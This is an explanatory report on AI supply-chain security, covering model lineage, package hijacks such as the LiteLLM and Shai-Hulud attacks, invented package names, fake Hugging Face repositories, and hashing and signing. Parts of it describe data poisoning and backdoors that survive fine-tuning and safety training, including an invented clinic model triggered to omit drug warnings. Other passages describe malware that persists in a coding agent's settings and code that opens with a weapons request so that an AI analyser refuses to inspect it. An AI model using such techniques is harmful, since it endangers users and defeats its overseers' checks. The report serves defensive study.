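# Software supply-chain risk in AI: tracing where models come from and checking that datasets are intact

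## What an AI system is built from, and how one bad part reaches many users

Most organisations that run an AI system made only a small part of it. The model usually comes from another company, much of the data from the public web, and the surrounding software from open-source projects whose authors the organisation has never dealt with. The AI supply chain is all the code, models, datasets and services from other parties that go into building and running the system. Any stored object that passes along the chain, such as a software package or a dataset, is an artifact.

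In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises something the victim already trusts, and the victim's normal installation or update process then delivers the malicious code, so the victim need not make any mistake. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes an attack on SolarWinds, a maker of IT-management software. Intruders gained access to the company's build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product, and SolarWinds' routine updates carried their code to its customers, including government networks. AI software is open to the same attack. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents appeared on 17 November 2026 with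 a credential stealer inside, and that the package went on working normally while the stealer ran. One bad release can reach many firms. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that analysts linked data stolen in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to AI models, to 2,488 corporate domains.

### The parts and who supplies them

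An AI system contains ordinary software plus several kinds of part that ordinary software lacks.

| Part | What it does | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Train, load and serve the model | Open-source projects, through public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour | An AI company or research group, or a volunteer who has adapted its release |
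| Tokenizer and configuration files | The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input; the configuration describes the model's structure and settings | Whoever published the weights, usually in the same download |
| Training data | The examples from which training computes the weights | Web crawls, dataset publishers, paid annotators, the system's own users |
| Retrieval data | Documents that the system looks up while answering and adds to the model's input | The organisation running the system, often with outside web pages or feeds |
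| Hosted model services | A model that runs on the provider's computers and answers over the internet | AI companies and cloud providers |

The name on a set of weights can mislead about who supplied the file, so a firm that believes it is using a well-known company's model may well be using a stranger's copy. People mostly get open-weight models, which anyone may download, from model hubs, which are public sites that host models and datasets. Hugging Face is the largest, with more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face (2026) reports that developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of its downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of them are individuals who take a large company's model, shrink or adapt it, and upload the result.

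The smaller files in the download need as much care as the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a changed tokenizer can alter how the system splits dangerous strings into tokens, and that a model's folder can include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Retrieval data and hosted services pose a different problem because they can change after a firm finishes testing. A supplier can edit a web page that the system consults, or the provider can put a new model behind the same service name.

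### Four layers of software

To see how much code an AI system involves, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) divided the software into four layers in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. Data acquisition covers the programs that collect, clean and label data. Model training covers the programs that turn data into weights, or one set of weights into another. Integration and inference covers the software that connects a trained model to prompts, retrieval data, outside tools and filters, and serves its answers ("inference" means running a trained model). The fourth layer is a shared substrate that supports the other three, made up of container images (ready-made software environments), build systems, monitoring tools and hardware drivers.

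Cesarano and Monperrus, both at KTH in Stockholm, then assembled a reference stack. They listed the roles that each layer needs, used a language model to propose open-source projects for each role, and kept the 48 projects for which they could find a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documenting use in production. These projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. The researchers followed the chain of dependencies to its end and found 11,508 packages. The stack contains about 392 million lines of code, with 82.6 million in the 48 projects and 309 million in their dependencies.

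No particular firm runs exactly this stack. It covers every role, including training models from scratch, and a firm that only downloads and serves a finished model would need far less. The count is also incomplete, because the researchers recorded only direct dependencies for C and C++ components, and graphics drivers that load at run time do not appear as links. So 392 million is best read as an order of magnitude. The proportion of code that nobody selected is more useful to someone choosing components. It is nearly four-fifths, so carefully vetting the 48 selected projects would still leave most of the code unexamined.

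The substrate was the largest layer, with 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of directly chosen code and most of the indirect dependencies. All the other layers depend on it, so an attacker who controls a build system can tamper with an organisation's data tools, training code and serving software without touching anything specific to AI.

### How one model becomes another

Models also depend on one another, in a way that has no close parallel in packages. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counts a model as derived if its makers started from another model's weights, but not if they only used the same architecture or code. A model's lineage is the record of which models and datasets it came from, and by what steps. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang et al., 2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on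 3 February 2026 and built a family network of 685,139 of them. The network relies on what uploaders declared, so it omits undeclared parentage, and the true number of derived models is probably higher.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, usually a much smaller dataset than the original, to adapt the model to a task or a style of answer. It changes the model's weights and produces a complete new weights file. Wei and colleagues counted 243,502 fine-tuned models.

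Adapters get a similar result for less money, and with 270,177 entries they are the largest group in the network. The developer leaves the original weights (the "base") unchanged and trains a small additional set, which the serving software loads on top. In LoRA, a widely used design, a layer with weight matrix W uses W + BA instead, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A of width 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an adapter works properly only with the exact base the developer trained it on, and that package managers do not enforce the match. A malicious adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing the base weights, so a firm that checks only the base will not detect it.

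Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with no further training. In the simplest version, each merged weight is λ times the matching weight in one parent plus (1 − λ) times the matching weight in the other, with λ between 0 and 1. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that people do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and that merged models make up roughly 30% of the entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard. Wei and colleagues found only 14,455 merged models across the whole hub, about 2% of their network. Merged models therefore seem to be concentrated on the leaderboard, where people go to choose a model. Anyone reviewing a merged model has to check the history of each parent.

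Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on an ordinary computer. Cesarano and Monperrus note that rounding the weights measurably reduces accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning. The network has 124,908 quantised models.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. No weights pass between them, so a distilled model is not "derived" in the sense that Longpre and colleagues use. Wei and colleagues have no category for it. Cesarano and Monperrus treat the student as a descendant of both the teacher and the set of outputs. That convention seems safer for tracing defects, since the student learns from the teacher's outputs, including any faults in them.

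### How a defect travels

Some of the defects passed on this way are deliberate. Data poisoning means putting material in training data to change what the trained model does. An attacker who controls the model can instead alter its weights or training process, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls model poisoning. Either method can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. The model otherwise performs as expected. NIST cites experiments in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning by its users, and others in which backdoors survived additional safety training.

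A model family can be large and span several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the descendants of one release of Granite, a language model from IBM. The release had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had children, yet the family had grown to 146 derivatives over five generations. Someone who adopts a fifth-generation model depends on the work of everyone who made its ancestors.

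The most heavily used families are far bigger. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The gap probably comes from different counting rules. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. By any of these counts, a defect in a popular Qwen base model could spread to a very large number of derivatives. Downloads are also concentrated, with the 200 most popular models on the hub accounting for 49.6% of them.

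These measures of exposure show how far a defect could spread, but they are not evidence that Qwen or Granite contains one. Not every defect survives every step, either. NIST's examples show that backdoors can persist through fine-tuning, but not that they usually do.

### An invented example: the clinic and model C

Consider an invented case. A firm that makes software for medical clinics wants to add a model that drafts letters to patients. The model has to run on the clinics' own computers, so it must be small. On a hub the firm finds model C, a quantised copy of a larger model, B. The makers of B fine-tuned it from A, an open-weight model from a big AI company, using D, a dataset of text from the public web. In short:

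A, fine-tuned on D → B, quantised → C

At least four parties contributed to the download: the company that trained A, whoever assembled D, the makers of B and the person who quantised B. The firm has no contract with any of them. It receives C, a tokenizer and some configuration files. The download doesn't include A, B or D, which affect the clinics only through the numbers in C. If someone planted text in D, or if the uploader quantised a different model and labelled the result as a copy of B, the files could still look normal. The firm also has to install packages to load and run C, and each package has its own suppliers.

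### What a hash can and cannot show

Software engineers have good tools for checking that a file is the right one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With SHA-256, a standard method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and in practice it changes completely if a single byte of the file changes. A digital signature is a value made with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Pinning means naming one exact version of a component, ideally by its hash, instead of accepting the latest. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends pinning every code dependency this way.

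All of these protect integrity, the property that an artifact has not changed since a stated moment. If the clinic firm records the hash of C on the day it finishes testing, it can later confirm that every clinic received the same file. But the protection begins only at that moment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cybersecurity agency, cautions that checksums and signatures verify data or a model against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. If C was bad when its uploader posted it, the hash will still match. The firm also cannot confirm that C was made from B by comparing their hashes, because quantisation rewrites the numbers and so produces an unrelated hash. To know who made C, from what and by what process, the firm needs a separate kind of evidence, called provenance.

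When the provenance of ordinary code is poorly documented, someone can still read the code. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a person can work out from the contents, from trained artifacts, such as weights and adapters, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection. When a package is updated, a standard tool lists the lines that differ, and a reviewer can see if one of them sends passwords to an unknown address. If the firm obtains both models A and B and compares them in the same way, it gets a list of perhaps billions of small numerical differences. Some may encode better medical vocabulary and some may encode a backdoor, but the firm cannot tell from the list which are which, because what a network has learned is spread across its weights.

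Reading source code gives only limited assurance in practice. Nobody reads 392 million lines of code, and the SolarWinds intruders' code reached customers in an official update. Still, a worried buyer can pay someone to read the part that matters and will usually get a definite answer. No one sells an equivalent service for model weights. NIST lists the study of models' internal mechanisms as one proposed way of finding backdoors, and adds that scanning model files for ordinary vulnerabilities will not detect a poisoned model.

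Ordinary software has another check that weights lack. If a program's build process is set up for it, an independent party can rebuild the program from its source code and get an identical file, so a different hash reveals tampering. Training does not repeat exactly even on the same machines, so rerunning the procedure that produced B would give different weights, and the mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

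The clinic firm could therefore handle its files correctly and still deploy a harmful model. For example, a poisoned page in D could have trained B to leave out drug warnings whenever a patient's notes contain a certain phrase, and this behaviour could have survived quantisation into C. The hash would still be correct and any signature would be valid. Test letters would read well because none of the test notes contains the phrase. For this situation, NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that bad output can do little damage. For the clinics, that might mean that a doctor checks each letter against the patient's prescriptions before it goes out.

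## Controlling the software packages around a model

The clinic firm cannot read model C's weights, but the packages that load and serve C are ordinary code, and the firm can control which versions it installs. Many LiteLLM users had no such control in March 2026, when the criminal group TeamPCP put malware into the package. The group got in through a security tool that LiteLLM's developers were running.

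### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

The tool was Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured automation job in late February and extracted a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua as saying that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

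On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release. They also tampered with Trivy's "action", a ready-made automation step that many projects use to run Trivy on the code-hosting site GitHub. Projects usually select an action by a version tag, a label that the action's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code. Their script stole credentials before running the genuine scan, so users saw the output they expected.

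LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its continuous integration (CI) system, which tests and packages new code automatically. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, give three causes for what followed in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026): the company had not pinned Trivy, all its CI steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although a scanner does not need them.

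On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed the project's GitHub repository, so reviewing the source code there would not have revealed the malware. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), keys to remote servers, cloud credentials and database passwords. It encrypted them and sent them to a lookalike of LiteLLM's domain.

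The first version ran its payload only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the payload. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a bug in that file made Python processes multiply until they crashed an engineer's machine. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, then alerted PyPI. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

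Accounts differ on how long the two LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is the most credible because its staff imposed the quarantine. They also received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is hard to reconcile with a quarantine at 40 minutes. For searching old logs, the wider window in LiteLLM's own guidance, which runs until 16:00 UTC, is the safer choice.

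Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image fixes the versions of its dependencies and did not draw on the compromised PyPI releases. Many others had no such protection. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute. The malicious versions averaged nearly 800 a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installs fetched the latest version rather than a fixed one.

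### Why AI software was exposed

LiteLLM passes requests to many companies' models, so it often has access to an API key, a kind of password, for each provider. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted by Help Net Security, point out that an attacker who compromises a package like this can collect those keys without breaking into any provider.

Many victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM. On the FutureSearch machine, it was installed as a dependency of a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM directly, of which 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed a malicious version. Most of these set a minimum version and no maximum. Library authors have a reason to leave the range open, because two libraries that require different exact versions of LiteLLM cannot share an installation. Whoever assembles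 the final application therefore has to pin the version, and first has to know that LiteLLM is in it. A bill of materials, or inventory of components, makes this quicker to check.

### Worms in the package registries

TeamPCP released a worm, a program that spreads itself, in the days before the LiteLLM attack, according to the security company Integrity360 (2026). By May 2026 the group was spreading another worm, Mini Shai-Hulud. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, it uses a stolen publishing token to list the other packages the token's owner maintains, adds itself to each one and publishes new versions (The Hacker News, *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account*, 2026). In one wave that month, the attackers released 639 malicious versions of 323 packages.

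The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that an earlier wave hit packages from Mistral AI, a French model developer, and from Guardrails AI. The malware also added itself to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it would run at each launch and could remain after the bad package was uninstalled. Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026) adds that the attackers stole some credentials and source code from OpenAI through two employees' accounts, and that OpenAI had to replace the certificates used to sign its software.

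Variants followed once the worm's source code appeared on GitHub. One of them, Hades, targeted PyPI in June, spreading through bioinformatics tools and AI-themed packages, among others. SC Media reports that the attackers created a package called langchain-core-mcp, a name similar to that of a well-known AI framework. They also began the malicious code with a request for help making weapons, apparently so that an AI system asked to analyse the file would refuse. TechNadu's *New PyPI Wave in Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Campaign* gives a running total of 411 malicious npm releases across 106 packages and 60 PyPI files across 37 packages. The worm was still circulating in September, when the security company Aikido found it in four new npm releases, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026).

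### Package names that coding models invent

All these campaigns relied on stolen accounts or on names that resemble real ones. Coding models have created another opening for attackers because their output sometimes includes instructions to install packages that do not exist. In a practice known as slopsquatting, an attacker can prompt the same model with common programming questions, collect the invented package names and publish malware under those names. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews uploads from new publishers.

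*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models name software packages that don't exist. The study generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, using one set of prompts drawn from the programming forum Stack Overflow and another written by a language model. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names. When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. This repetition helps attackers predict which invented names other users will see.

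The newest figures come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. In a November revision, Churilov checked each package name against the live registries and found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented. The best model of 2024 had scored 3.59%, so the leading models had not improved on it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could catch users of several companies' models. Churilov did not test agents that look packages up before installing them, which should do better.

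Small models that run on a user's own computer seem to do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that across eight models, some with under 2 billion weights, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information cut this to 11.5%.

Attackers have so far used few of the package names that models invent. Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months, and confirmed malware in one. Most of the others were not inspected, so more may contain malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. Hijacked packages look like the larger danger for now, but that could change if coding agents install the packages they name without a person checking them. Kovacs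 (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports a demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

Checking that a package name exists on PyPI is a weak defence, since a successful attacker has already registered it. A person should check who publishes an unfamiliar package and how long it has existed before adding it to a project.

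### Lockfiles, and the gap PyPI closed

A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects any file that does not match. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze", which lists installed packages, is not a lockfile, because it has no hashes. An application with a lockfile from before 24 March was safe from the bad LiteLLM releases unless someone regenerated the file during the attack. In that case the lockfile would have recorded the malicious version, and every later build would have installed it with a matching hash.

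Locking package versions creates maintenance work. Updates, including security fixes, no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to decide when to install each one. A library author's lockfile also does not protect the library's users, whose installers choose versions afresh.

Build tools need the same controls. After the Trivy attack, Aqua advised projects to select GitHub actions by the full hash of the code, because a tag can be changed to point to different code. GitHub had displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, so the badge is not a substitute for selecting by hash.

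Pinning a PyPI package by version alone used to leave a similar gap. One release can contain several files for different systems and Python versions, and a project could add files years after publishing the release. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced in July that releases more than 14 days old no longer accept new files. PyPI knew of no attack that had used the gap. The change mainly affects projects that add support for a new Python version to an old release, because they must now publish a new one. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, PyPI found only 56 that had added files for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. PyPI tells users not to rely on the limit yet because they have no official way to check whether a release is closed, so pinning by hash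 remains safer.

### Protecting the publishing step

A firm that publishes packages also has to keep attackers from publishing in its name. PyPI recommends replacing the stored password with Trusted Publishers, a system in which the project's build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token. The token soon expires, so a thief has little time to use it. Only some build services qualify, and LiteLLM had been using one that PyPI does not list, so adopting the system meant moving its release process.

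FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. Trusted Publishers would have removed the password that TeamPCP stole, but attackers got around them seven weeks later. On 11 May, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the US government's vulnerability record, describes the method. Code from an outside contributor's copy of the project contaminated a cache, a store of files that later build jobs reuse. Malicious code then ran inside a genuine build job and read the short-lived token from memory.

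The TanStack packages even carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of the process and inputs that produced an artifact. These statements were true because TanStack's own release system had published the files. Attestations would have been more useful against the LiteLLM uploads, which bypassed the usual release process, because a missing attestation could have warned users.

Trusted publishing can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in npm's version that exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

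Separating the build steps limits what any one compromised tool can reach. LiteLLM is splitting its CI system into four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner can no longer read publishing credentials. The TanStack case suggests that the environments should not share caches either. This work takes engineering time, and LiteLLM stopped releasing new versions for several days while it rebuilt. PyPI also suggests requiring a maintainer to approve each release, which slows publishing but lets the maintainer stop an unplanned release.

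### Waiting for others to find the malware

A firm can also refuse to install any release until it is a few days old. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. Three days would have been more than enough in March, when PyPI quarantined the hijacked LiteLLM versions in under three hours. The same group hijacked Telnyx, a telephony package, three days later, and PyPI quarantined those versions in under four hours. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default, according to SecurityWeek.

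A cooldown works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime. Security researchers scan PyPI regularly, but it was a user whose machine had crashed who raised the alarm about LiteLLM. If nearly everyone waited, fewer users would discover malware by chance, and detection would depend more on the scanners. Malware that stays hidden for longer than three days would still get through.

Waiting also delays fixes for vulnerabilities that attackers already know about, leaving the old version exposed in the meantime. Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, therefore exempt security updates from the wait by default, and PyPI advises firms that use cooldowns to scan for known vulnerabilities as well.

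An attacker who controls a maintainer's account can abuse the exemption by describing any release as an urgent fix. A sensible rule is to skip the wait only when an independent advisory confirms the vulnerability and the firm's own system is exposed to it. If outsiders can reach the clinic firm's model server, the firm might read the changed code, try the release on a machine that holds no credentials, and install the fix the same day. An update that only adds features can wait the full three days.

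## Checking that a model is the one its publisher released

After securing its packages, the clinic firm still has to download model C, and it should first check which account offers it. On Hugging Face, a model's identifier consists of the account name and the model name, written Author/ModelName. Anyone can register an available account name and give a model any name.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a model that detects and removes personal information in text. By 7 May an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The one difference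 was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that steals passwords.

The page displayed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, says both numbers are almost certainly inflated, so the true number of victims is unknown. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that matched one of two patterns for automatically generated names, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. A high download count is also weak evidence that a repository can be trusted, since someone apparently faked this one in under a day.

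Some of the same accounts followed a second uploader, whose six repositories used the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These repositories contained a script that did nearly the same thing as the Privacy Filter script and fetched its commands from the same web address, but the two scripts had unrelated hashes. A blocklist containing only one of the hashes would have missed the other script. Hashes are therefore a poor way to recognise variants of a malicious file, although they work well for confirming that a file is the expected one.

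The safest way to find a genuine account is to start at the publisher's website and follow its link to the hub. Reading the model card carefully would not have helped here, because OpenAI had written most of it.

### When an account name changes hands

A correctly spelled account name can still belong to the wrong person, because anyone can register a Hugging Face name after the organisation that held it deletes its account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 how an attacker could use this.

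If the owner deleted the account without transferring its models, programs that request them get an error. If an attacker then registers the name and uploads a model under the old title, those programs work again but load the attacker's files. The danger is harder to notice after a merger, when an organisation transfers its models to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new account, so users see no interruption. But if an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops working and requests go to the attacker's version.

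Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. On each, the researchers found models whose authors' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their servers. Both platforms deployed it. On Google's platform, they got into a container with limited access to anything else. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint running the model, which would have given an attacker initial access to a customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names an attacker could claim, sometimes in a default setting that users might never check.

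Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. Unit 42 reported no comparable change by Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk remained. Google's scan doesn't protect a firm whose own code fetches models directly from Hugging Face. Such a firm has to search its code for model names, including in comments and default settings, and treat each one as a dependency.

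### Pinning and hashing model C

Unit 42 mainly advises pinning a model to a commit, a saved state of its repository. Without a pin, the usual loading command fetches the latest version. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a version-control system that identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents. Someone who takes over an account name cannot in practice recreate the pinned commit, so a program that requests it gets an error instead of a malicious model.

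A pin determines what the firm requests. To check what it received, the firm needs a manifest, a list of every file in the release with the hash of each. For model C the manifest might look like this, with invented hashes shortened from 64 characters:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| model-c-q4.gguf | 7b1e90c4…d2a8 |
| tokenizer.json | 41f6ce07…93b5 |
| config.json | e8025da3…0c7f |
| chat_template.jinja | 95ac3b18…6e41 |

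The publisher signs the manifest, so one signature covers all four files. The firm first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the signer it expects. It then computes the hash of each file it downloaded and compares it with the one in the manifest. It should reject the download if any hash differs or a file is missing. It should also reject the download if it contains a file that the manifest does not list, since an extra script can do as much harm as an altered one.

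Suppose an attacker changes one byte in the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The weights are unchanged and the model still loads normally, but the template's hash no longer matches the one in the publisher's signed manifest. If the attacker writes the new hash into the manifest, the manifest no longer matches its signature, and the attacker cannot make a new signature without the publisher's private key.

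*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because projects often sign only some of their files and keep editing templates and configuration afterwards. A signature on the weights file alone would not detect it. Signing the whole release, and verifying all of it when the model runs, prevents the attack.

Suppose the uploader of C replaces the weights on Wednesday and signs a new manifest. A clinic that installed C on Monday has the model that the firm tested. A clinic that installs "latest" on Thursday gets a different model with a valid signature, so no check fails, although the firm's test results no longer apply. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that a signature check on its own accepts anything the trusted signer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage can therefore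 substitute an older version with a known flaw, or another model from the same publisher. The firm needs the pin to fix the version and the signature to establish who released it.

Hashing a file adds little time if the software does it during the download. Kliukovkin measured the added time on a cloud server with files of up to 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Reading the largest file again afterwards to hash it added 53%, which lengthened the job from 37 minutes to 57. For a file as small as C, either method should take seconds.

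An attacker who can replace a model's files can also delete the signature stored beside them, so a system that only logs a warning when the signature is missing gives no protection. Kliukovkin has proposed a check for KServe, an open-source platform for running models, that would prevent a model from starting if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. The same attacker could then keep the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this better than running an unverified model. The check would run in the component that downloads the files, because a reference checked earlier can point to different files by the time the download begins. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

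### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signed manifests in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as a separate file containing the list of hashes and one signature over the whole list, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. The list can include datasets as well as weights and tokenizers. Publishers can sign with their existing certificates, a bare key pair, or Sigstore.

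A publisher with an ordinary signing key must keep it secret for as long as anyone relies on it, because a thief who copies the key can sign files in the publisher's name. Sigstore is a signing system that avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an account the signer already has. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and the signing program creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate, valid only for minutes, stating that the new public key belongs to that account. The program signs the manifest, discards the private key and enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without detection. *Sentry* (2025), which builds on Sigstore to authenticate models and datasets, describes the log as recording identities and signatures.

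Most users check the certificate long after it has expired, so they rely on the log entry as evidence that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this design greatly reduces the work of managing keys. The risk of theft remains, because anyone who takes over the signer's account can sign through it. The false signature would appear in the public log, where the real owner could find it if someone was monitoring the entries.

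A user who verifies a model has to supply the identity that should have signed it. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, require both the signer's identity and the login provider. The uploader of the fake Privacy Filter could also have signed it through Sigstore, and the signature would have been valid for whatever account they used. So the check protects only users who learned the real publisher's signing identity from somewhere other than the page they are checking.

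### Who signs models

NVIDIA uses OMS to sign all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, that signs models automatically when they are uploaded. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, lists the software as alpha. Kliukovkin found in 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models but that checking signatures at download was still manual.

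Nobody appears to have published the share of popular models that carried a signature in 2026. The best measurement of Hugging Face is old and covers signatures on individual commits, which predate OMS. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found 1,240 signed commits among the 2.02 million made in 2023 to the models it examined, fewer than one in a thousand. Hugging Face's website marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers could not find out why the others failed, and anyone checking a signature had to rely on the label the website displayed.

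On Maven Central, a registry of Java packages that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had signatures in the same year. On Docker Hub, where signing was optional and fairly well supported, the figure was 1.0%. Better tools may therefore not lead to many more signed models on the model hubs unless a hub requires signing or, as in the Kaggle prototype, signs models for their authors.

The clinic firm should therefore expect C to be unsigned. It can still sign its own manifest of the files it tested and distribute C to the clinics from its own storage, as Unit 42 recommends for sensitive systems, so that the clinics don't depend on the hub at all.

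### A signed original and an unsigned copy

Even if the makers of B had signed their release, the signature would not cover C, because somebody else quantised it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether an outsider could check a file like C by repeating the quantisation. If the firm quantised B the same way and got a file with the same hash as C, it would know that C was a faithful quantisation of B. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on ordinary computers. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation.

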